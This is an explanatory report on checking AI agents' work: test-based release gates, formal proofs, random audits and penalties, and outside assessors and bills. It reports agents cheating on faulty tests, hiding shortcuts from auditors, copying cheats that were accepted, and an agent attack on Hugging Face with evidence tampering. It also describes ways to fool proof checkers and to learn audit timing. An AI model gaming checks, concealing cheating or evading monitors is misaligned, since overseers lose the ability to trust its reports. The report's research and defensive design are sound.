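A release gate that requires more evidence can also be wrong in more ways. Sion and April tested a simple rule that released a program only if it passed the visible tests and all the verifier's tests. All 15 of the producer's final programs were correct, so every block was a mistake.

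| Who wrote the tests | Blocked on raw evidence | Blocked after repair of the test software | Blocked on valid tests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh Sonnet, both stages | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Fresh Sonnet, specification only | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Fresh Sonnet, with the program from the start | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, both stages | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the original blocks occurred because the test software could not run sound tests and recorded them as failures. A gate should treat a test that could not run as missing evidence. This may still justify a delay, but it gives the producer nothing to fix. The two-stage Sonnet verifier, which had caught the most planted faults, also blocked the most correct programs.

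The figure of 8 is a better guide to practice than the figure of 2, because a company that has asked an agent to build something new has no reference program like the one Sion and April needed to identify the valid tests. Even the last two blocks were probably undeserved, because they came from tests about unusual passwords that the reference program happened to accept but the specification did not mention.

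False blocks change the arithmetic of whether verification is worth its cost. In the earlier example, 5% of changes were faulty, a \$2 review cut the miss rate from 90% to 40%, and it paid for itself once a released fault cost more than \$80. Suppose each false block also takes \$100 of an engineer's time to resolve. If the gate blocks 2 in 15 correct changes, the review pays only when a fault costs more than

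$$\frac{2 + 0.95 \times \frac{2}{15} \times 100}{0.05 \times 0.5} \approx \$590.$$

At 8 in 15, the threshold is about \$2,100. A gate that strict may suit a payment system, but people working on less critical software will probably look for ways around it.

The time needed to resolve a block depends on what the gate reports. Sion and April recommend showing the human which tests the producer disputes and why, since the producer had already identified most of the invalid ones. If the gate reports only "block", the engineer has to work out again which tests are invalid.

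### Why the study could not measure the gate's main benefit

The purpose of a gate is to stop bad work, and the natural measure is its *recall*:

$$\frac{\text{faulty programs that the gate blocks}}{\text{all faulty programs}}.$$

In this study, both numbers were zero, because the planted faults never went through the gate as a producer's own work.

Measuring recall to within roughly 10 percentage points would take about 100 faulty programs. If the producer failed 30% of the time, getting that many would take more than 300 runs, compared with the study's 15. Sion and April also call for a study of whether people make better release decisions with their report than with ordinary test results, since nobody has yet shown that they do.

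### Proofs that a small program can check

For a critical guarantee, the contract can require a mathematical proof instead of tests. The producer writes the claim and its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks that each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. The part of the program that accepts or rejects the proof, the *kernel*, is deliberately small. De Moura (2026), the chief architect of the proof assistant Lean, notes in *Lean* that other programs can also check an exported proof independently.

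Checking proofs with a kernel avoids much of the difficulty with AI judges. The kernel checks whether each step is valid, regardless of the producer's motives or how confident its report sounds. The number of earlier failed attempts doesn't matter either, because resubmitting an invalid proof does not make it valid. A proof also covers every case its statement describes, while a test suite covers only a sample.

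Until recently, proofs about software took experts years of work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find crashes. Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a property of the compiled program. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked them.

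EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries. They establish that each program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, too many to test exhaustively. The work took a few weeks, and Claude patched some bugs along the way.

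The guarantee covers only particular entry points in single-threaded programs, running on a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux with a fixed amount of memory. It rules out only crashes and similar failures, so an image library that turned every picture blank would still satisfy it. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of some targets it could not prove, which serve the same purpose as the "not verified" entries in Sion and April's report.

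Proofs can cover much richer properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that the two parties to a conversation are who they claim to be. A human guided an agent in writing the specification, and the system accepted other agents' proofs only if Lean's kernel checked them against the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. People have to trust those 26,000 lines, about 0.4% of the total, and the kernel checks the rest.

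### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement. It cannot confirm that the statement means what someone wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, illustrates this with a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \ge 3: \quad a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

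This statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, because writing a statement is separate from proving it.

People would discover that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose an agent proves that repeating a payment never creates a second transaction if the app has already received a confirmation. The proof may be flawless, but an app normally retries because no confirmation arrived, and the statement does not cover that case.

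A paper's Lean proof may not cover its main claim, as some of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 show. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of many of the proofs, with more to follow. According to Xena, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader could mistake the presence of Lean code for a check on the whole paper.

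OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the checking helps, because around 45% of the papers had Lean code, and three papers chosen at random would all lack it about 17% of the time.

Checking a statement can be a lot of work. One Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional groups on the list.

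According to Xena, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom proved it. A wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list, making the claim that the list is complete false and therefore unprovable. This reasoning works for a statement that is hard to satisfy by accident, but it offers little assurance about a weak guarantee for a payment service.

An agent can exploit some weak statements. For example, a challenge may ask the solver to fill in a definition by supplying a statement equivalent to an open conjecture and proving the equivalence. The documentation of a checking tool for Lean points out that a solver can supply the conjecture itself and trivially prove that it is equivalent to itself. The kernel will accept this proof, so someone has to read the answer.

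Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the specification and the model of the program becomes the hard part. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but the examples above support their claim.

### When the proof is about a copy of the program

A proof about software may concern a formal copy of the code instead of the code that runs. The copy has to match the running code, and the kernel cannot check this either. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes a gate for this problem in CPython, the program that runs most Python code. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrites each function in Lean line by line, and the project tests the copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone attempts a proof. A function counts only after an agent that did not write it has reviewed and accepted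 the work.

By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the website marked the rest as "written, not yet accepted" or "not started". The work had produced 418 bug reports about Python, about 55 of which concerned faults that can crash it or corrupt memory. The gate still relies on testing to check that the copy matches the original, and on an AI reviewer to judge the result. Chaudhuri and colleagues avoid needing a copy by working on the machine code itself, but they have to trust their description of the processor.

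### What the checker takes for granted

A proof also depends on its *axioms*, statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Mathematics needs a few, and Lean has a standard set. But a producer can add its own, so an agent could declare as an axiom that retries never create a second transaction. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore includes a check that a proof uses only the standard axioms. It also includes a check that the file with the main theorem is part of what Lean compiles, because Lean reports no errors in a file it doesn't compile.

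Other assumptions can be harder to spot. In an outside review, the Ethereum Foundation examined Lean proofs about SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, and listed what the developers had assumed and what they had proved. Some assumptions were ordinary, such as the correctness of Lean's kernel. Others concerned SP1 itself, including that its memory behaves consistently. The developers had disclosed these in their announcement, but a buyer who read only the words "formally verified" would not have known about them.

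The kernel can also be wrong. As Xena notes, Lean has had a *soundness bug*, a fault that could let it accept a proof of a false statement, and it may have others. Checking the proof with a second, separately written program reduces this risk, but Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason not to assume that the two programs' errors are fully independent.

The Lean reference manual recommends a stricter procedure for proofs from an untrusted producer, such as an "unaligned AI". The person who wants the proof writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool builds the producer's proof in a sandbox and exports it. Outside the sandbox, where the producer's code cannot interfere, the tool rechecks the proof with the kernel, another checker or both, and confirms that the theorem matches the trusted file. This should defeat tricks like the one in Zheng and colleagues' example, where a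 setting turned off part of the proof checker. The main things left to trust are the sandbox, the checkers and the statement.

Even an ordinary check may take more computing power than an outsider has. When Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, the company asked Xena's writer to look at the 13-million-line result. The writer's own computer ran out of memory, and the writer told Anthropic that no claim about the work was possible until the code compiled. Anthropic then lent the writer a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled.

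## Audits, penalties and the power to enforce them

A release gate needs evidence about every result that passes through it. When checking them all would take too much time or money, someone can check a random sample and penalise any cheating they find, as tax authorities do. The penalty is meant to make cheating not worth the risk, even in the cases that nobody checks.

### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. Let $p$ be the chance of an audit, $q$ the chance that an audit detects the misconduct, $S$ the penalty and $G$ the gain from misconduct. Audits deter misconduct when

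$$p \times q \times S > G.$$

Suppose a shortcut is worth 10 points to an agent, the penalty is 200 points and an audit detects 90% of shortcuts. To deter it, the audit rate must exceed $10/(0.9 \times 200)$, or about 6% of cases. If the agent hides its shortcuts well enough to cut detection to 10%, the auditor has to check more than half of all cases. Doubling the penalty halves the number of audits needed.

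The formula assumes that a cheat keeps the gain even after detection. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) uses a version in which the cheat loses it. A 10% chance of detection then requires a penalty of at least 9 times the gain, and a 5% chance requires 19 times. The required penalty is much higher if a cheat can secretly run the audit five times and submit only an attempt that missed the fault, because the cheat is then caught only if all five attempts find it. With a 10% chance each time, the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

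### Penalties for an agent whose objective someone else wrote

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents. With people, penalties can replace inspection only up to a point, because a person can lose only so much money and workers want extra pay for a job that carries a risk of heavy punishment. An AI developer writes the training objective and so chooses the size of the penalty. A task worth 10 points can carry a penalty of 200 points or 20,000.

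In the model, the developer commits in advance to a random draw that determines how each piece of work will be evaluated. The agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much to conceal, for example by rewriting its command history.

Suppose that in the example above, the agent loses 4 points by hiding a shortcut, but doing so cuts the chance of detection from 90% to 10%. The value of a shortcut is the gain minus the average penalty and any points lost by hiding it. Honest work has a value of zero.

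| Audit rate | Value of an open shortcut | Value of a hidden shortcut | Agent's best choice | Chance of catching the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.4 | 5.6 | Open shortcut | 1.8% |
| 5% | 1 | 5 | Hidden shortcut | 0.5% |
| 20% | −26 | 2 | Hidden shortcut | 2% |
| 35% | −53 | −1 | Honest work | – |

Gans and Holden prove that stronger auditing can lead an agent it doesn't deter to hide its shortcut, so that the auditor catches it less often. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 5%, for example, can have this effect. A fall in detected cheating is therefore poor evidence that cheating has stopped. Stronger auditing can also increase the harm to outsiders, because an agent may damage other people's systems while hiding what it did.

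To deter the agent, the audit rate must be high enough for every way of hiding the shortcut, including not hiding it at all. If method $c$ costs the agent $k(c)$ and leaves a detection chance of $q(c)$, the rate must exceed

$$p^* = \max_c \frac{G - k(c)}{q(c)\,S}.$$

In the example, the open shortcut requires auditing 6% of cases and the hidden one 30%, so the audit rate must be 30%. If hiding lowered the agent's payoff by 9 points instead of 4, auditing about 6% would be enough. But Gans and Holden point out that hiding may lower the payoff only slightly when the agent uses the developer's computing resources. If hiding doesn't lower it at all, the required rate rises to 50%.

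The developer doesn't know how much a particular agent gains from cheating or how well it can hide. Rare audits can still deter every type of agent under three conditions:

- The evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it.
- The agent cannot learn whether it faces an audit before it acts.
- The penalty can be larger than the loss of the task's reward.

With a penalty of 20,000 points, auditing a little over 0.3% of cases would be enough in the example. But this fails if the agent can find out in advance whether a case will be audited. If finding out takes 1 point, and the agent then takes the shortcut only when there is no audit, it earns $10(1-p) - 1$ points on average. A bigger penalty makes no difference because the agent never incurs it, and the auditor would have to check 90% of cases to remove the gain. Rare audits with severe penalties are especially vulnerable, since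 the agent will usually find that no audit is coming and that it can cheat safely.

Randomly choosing between graders may also help deter reward hacking. Suppose an exploit earns 10 points from one grader and nothing from another, while honest work earns 5 from both. The averages are equal if each grader is equally likely, but an agent trained to avoid risk, meaning variation in its score, will choose honest work. Gans and Holden find that enough risk aversion can deter an exploit if the grader that would expose it scores it below honest work, after subtracting what the agent loses by hiding it. But greater risk aversion can also make an agent that still uses the exploit hide it more.

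### Credit for stopping

If the agent can erase all the evidence for less than the shortcut is worth, $q(c)$ is zero and $p^*$ is infinite, so no audit rate or penalty will deter every type of agent. The developer then has to keep better evidence, make concealment harder or reduce what the agent gains by cheating.

Giving an agent credit for stopping when a task is impossible can remove its incentive to cheat. Suppose that stopping earns nothing and that the only penalty for cheating is to lose the 10-point reward. If $d$ is the overall chance of detection, cheating earns $10(1-d)$ points on average, which is more than stopping earns unless detection is certain. With a 60% chance of detection, cheating earns 4 points on average, so a 5-point credit would make stopping the better choice.

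The 5-point credit would also reward an agent for abandoning a solvable task that it thought it had less than a 50% chance of finishing. Someone therefore has to check whether the task was impossible, or the credit has to be small.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a simple model of reinforcement learning to study penalties for detected cheating. In the model, a penalty can restore honest effort on tasks that a system is confident it can solve. On other tasks, it replaces open cheating with hidden cheating if the effort of hiding is smaller than the penalty it avoids and hidden cheating is still more rewarding than honest work. When a task is unsolvable and both cheating and hiding take little effort, only near-certain detection prevents hidden cheating. Hochberg finds that withdrawing the reward for cheating, or rewarding honest reports that a task is impossible, does not always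 encourage hiding.

Gans and Holden consider withdrawing the reward too weak a penalty, since the agent risks nothing by trying to cheat, while Hochberg sees an advantage in it because it gives the agent less reason to hide. They agree that the agent should get credit for stopping, and some evidence from real AI models supports this. In ImpossibleBench, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for help reduced its cheating far more than a stricter warning did.

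Penalties should also encourage an agent that has already cheated to report what it did. A light penalty does this but makes cheating more attractive in the first place, while a heavy penalty deters cheating but discourages reporting. Gans and Holden show that sometimes no single penalty can achieve both aims. They suggest a separate penalty for continuing after the breach, which works only if the agent would find it hard enough to continue without leaving evidence.

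### What the theory says about the Hugging Face incident

Gans and Holden use these conditions to explain why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to get past a check that didn't exist. Most of the tasks discussed had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and the disqualification the agents expected would only have denied them credit for the task, so trying to cheat was never worse than stopping. Agents that thought they were already disqualified had nothing more to lose. Because OpenAI had fixed the scorer in advance, information about how it worked was valuable.

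The agents tried to alter the evidence, but it still showed the main violation. Gans and Holden therefore blame the size of the penalty and the timing of the draw, both of which OpenAI controlled.

*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the same incident and puts more emphasis on the records. In its model, agents attack the records only if they expect an audit, can reach the records it will use, and think they have a good enough chance of escaping detection. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the attack, but if agents don't expect an audit, the evaluation is useless.

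Both accounts imply that OpenAI should not respond by auditing less. But neither has been tested on a second incident, and it is easy to build a model that fits events already known.

### Whether agents respond to penalties as modelled

The agent in Gans and Holden's model understands the odds of an audit and acts on them, but real agents may not. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), which studies incentives for agents with unknown preferences and abilities, describes an AI system's behaviour as a by-product of training rather than something its developer explicitly chose. Gans and Holden concede that, for an AI system, "a nominal sanction need not change its ranking of actions".

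Rare penalties are difficult for a model to learn from. In the example with a 20,000-point penalty, an audit rate of 0.3% and a 10% detection chance would mean that about one hidden shortcut in 3,300 is penalised. Reinforcement learning changes a model through the rewards it actually receives, whereas a person can anticipate a punishment from reading the rule. Thousands of successful shortcuts could therefore reinforce the habit before the first penalty arrived. Many training methods also rescale or cap rewards, which limits how large a penalty can be in practice.

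Telling agents that an auditor will review their work has had little clear effect. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. In half of the 600 runs, the instructions said that a human auditor would review every file change. This warning's effect on cheating was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses. The two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

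Ozer and Nti then added one sentence saying that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it. No agent cheated in the 280 further runs, which covered seven models. Many of the agents had apparently been resolving a conflict between their instructions in the wrong way, and a clear rule is a better remedy for that than a penalty. However, the experiment is a weak test of Becker's condition because the auditor's note mentioned no penalty and nobody trained the models with one.

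In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents were more likely to break a rule against posting about their own tasks in a team chat if they were told that the chat was monitored. Of those told, 6.3% broke the rule, compared with 3.2% of the others. Only 60 of the 1,260 agents posted, and most of the posts came from DeepSeek agents, so the result may not apply to other models. The notice may have increased posting just by drawing attention to the chat.

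A developer therefore needs to measure whether a penalty worked. Hochberg proposes comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one. If the training monitor detects much less cheating but the independent monitor does not, the model has probably learned to evade the training monitor. The Qwen team's figures for its shortcut monitor did not include this comparison.

### Reward hacking as a problem of institutional design

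Another approach is to design the whole system of checks as an institution, much like a legal system. Nobody can write a reward that anticipates every case, and a developer who patches one exploit at a time has to keep up with an agent that keeps getting better at searching for new ones. It may be better to give the agent legitimate ways to object and to have several separate verifiers check one another.

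An agent with an impossible task could appeal, but it would have to supply evidence that a separate verifier can check, such as proof that a required file is missing, and estimate the chance $r$ that its appeal will succeed. The developer would score that estimate with the Brier score, $(r-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails, and a lower score is better. If the true chance is 20%, an agent that claims 90% averages 0.65, and one that claims 20% averages 0.16. An honest estimate therefore gets the best average score. The developer would also need to plant some impossible tasks, or agents could learn never to appeal.

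After the task, the agent would enter a separate stage in which it earns credit for accurately reporting any cheating. A verifier with an archive of past exploits would also look for cheating. If their reports disagree, a stronger verifier would investigate, with a person as the final judge. The stronger verifier would also check a random sample of cases in which neither the agent nor the first verifier reported cheating, since the agent may have hidden a cheat that the verifier missed. The credit for confessing must not affect how the agent learns to do the task, or the agent might cheat to have something to confess.

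*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) draws on human institutions to recommend combining random audits with audits triggered by suspicious behaviour, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. A weak suspicion would lead to closer monitoring, a stronger one to limits on communication, and a well-supported finding to a penalty.

The legal comparison is useful but imperfect. Developers can see far more of an agent's activity than a court can see of a person's, and they control the agent's incentives. They also put much more pressure on the system, because training searches for weaknesses over a huge number of attempts. The full system is still a proposal, and it depends on the final verifier being right, though similar verifiers may share the same blind spots. The appeal is its strongest part, since there is evidence that agents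 cheat less when they have a legitimate way out.

### When the record shows that cheating was accepted

Institutions also influence behaviour through what they visibly tolerate. In Vaid's experiments, agents worked on ImpossibleBench problems with one faulty test, and a rule prohibited them from writing code for particular test inputs. The system automatically labelled code "accepted" in the team's shared record if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

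That comparison apparently comes from teams whose records built up naturally, so part of the difference may come from the problems they were given. A problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts its teammates too. Vaid avoided this in later experiments by planting the records. With one accepted cheat in the record instead of none, GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate rose from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

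Agents seem to treat the labels partly as permission. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing any example. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when their record was empty and they weren't told this. But agents can also learn how to cheat from the example, which would explain why many copied a cheat labelled "rejected".

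One experiment comes close to a test of deterrence. Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. The share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

Warnings worked much better before the system accepted the cheat. After an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was labelled "accepted". In another experiment with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without.

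Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. Both measures are sensible, but the experiments included neither. Most runs used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Someone outside an AI company has to be able to penalise it, even though the company can penalise its own agents. Gans and Holden blame the Hugging Face incident on a penalty and a scorer that OpenAI had both chosen itself. Hochberg argues that companies should report to an outside body their incidents, the fixes they applied and independent checks of the results, because the companies hold the evidence needed to judge whether a fix worked.

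Some companies have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

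OpenAI followed in November 2026 with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

Readers can't see what was redacted from a report, so they depend on the assessor to say how much it matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was left out. Any arrangement that allows redactions should require a statement like this, which reveals no company secrets.

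Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. Gyges also cites METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the right to publish without a veto answers part of the criticism. The main objection remains, because Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and METR cannot order it to change anything.

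Assessors also depend on the company they are assessing for resources. During METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, its researchers repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text they could process with its models. Hall and Thompson report that the limit rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. OpenAI agreed each time, but a less cooperative company could have slowed the investigation by refusing.

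### The lawsuit and the bills before Congress

A government can act without a company's consent. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A court can order a company to hand over evidence, which no embedded assessor can do. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and covers only the conduct in dispute.

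UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) describes two bipartisan bills that members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. The original FRONTIER Act built on a discussion draft from June and included independent audits, incident reporting and continuing assessments.

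Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI as of December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. A revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. None of these proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

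Gans and Holden remove the limits on penalties for AI agents, but a law can fine a company only up to a limit. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* models a company that responds to a penalty by changing its harmful conduct just enough that the regulator has to detect it again. When penalties are capped, a modest increase in monitoring can give the regulator more work without reducing the harm. Only an investment in monitoring above a certain threshold breaks this cycle, and a small new office in the Commerce Department could easily fall short of that threshold.

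Most of these measures concern the company or its models, not the work that agents do for customers. Embedded assessors can read agents' records inside the company if their terms allow it, and California's suit concerns what agents did in one incident. An emergency shutdown could stop agents, but it would not show whether their work was sound. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering that work, because its liability rule would apply to what a model does after release. But the rule would protect third parties rather than customers, so a customer whose agent faked its test results would still have to discover the problem and seek a remedy under the contract with the supplier.
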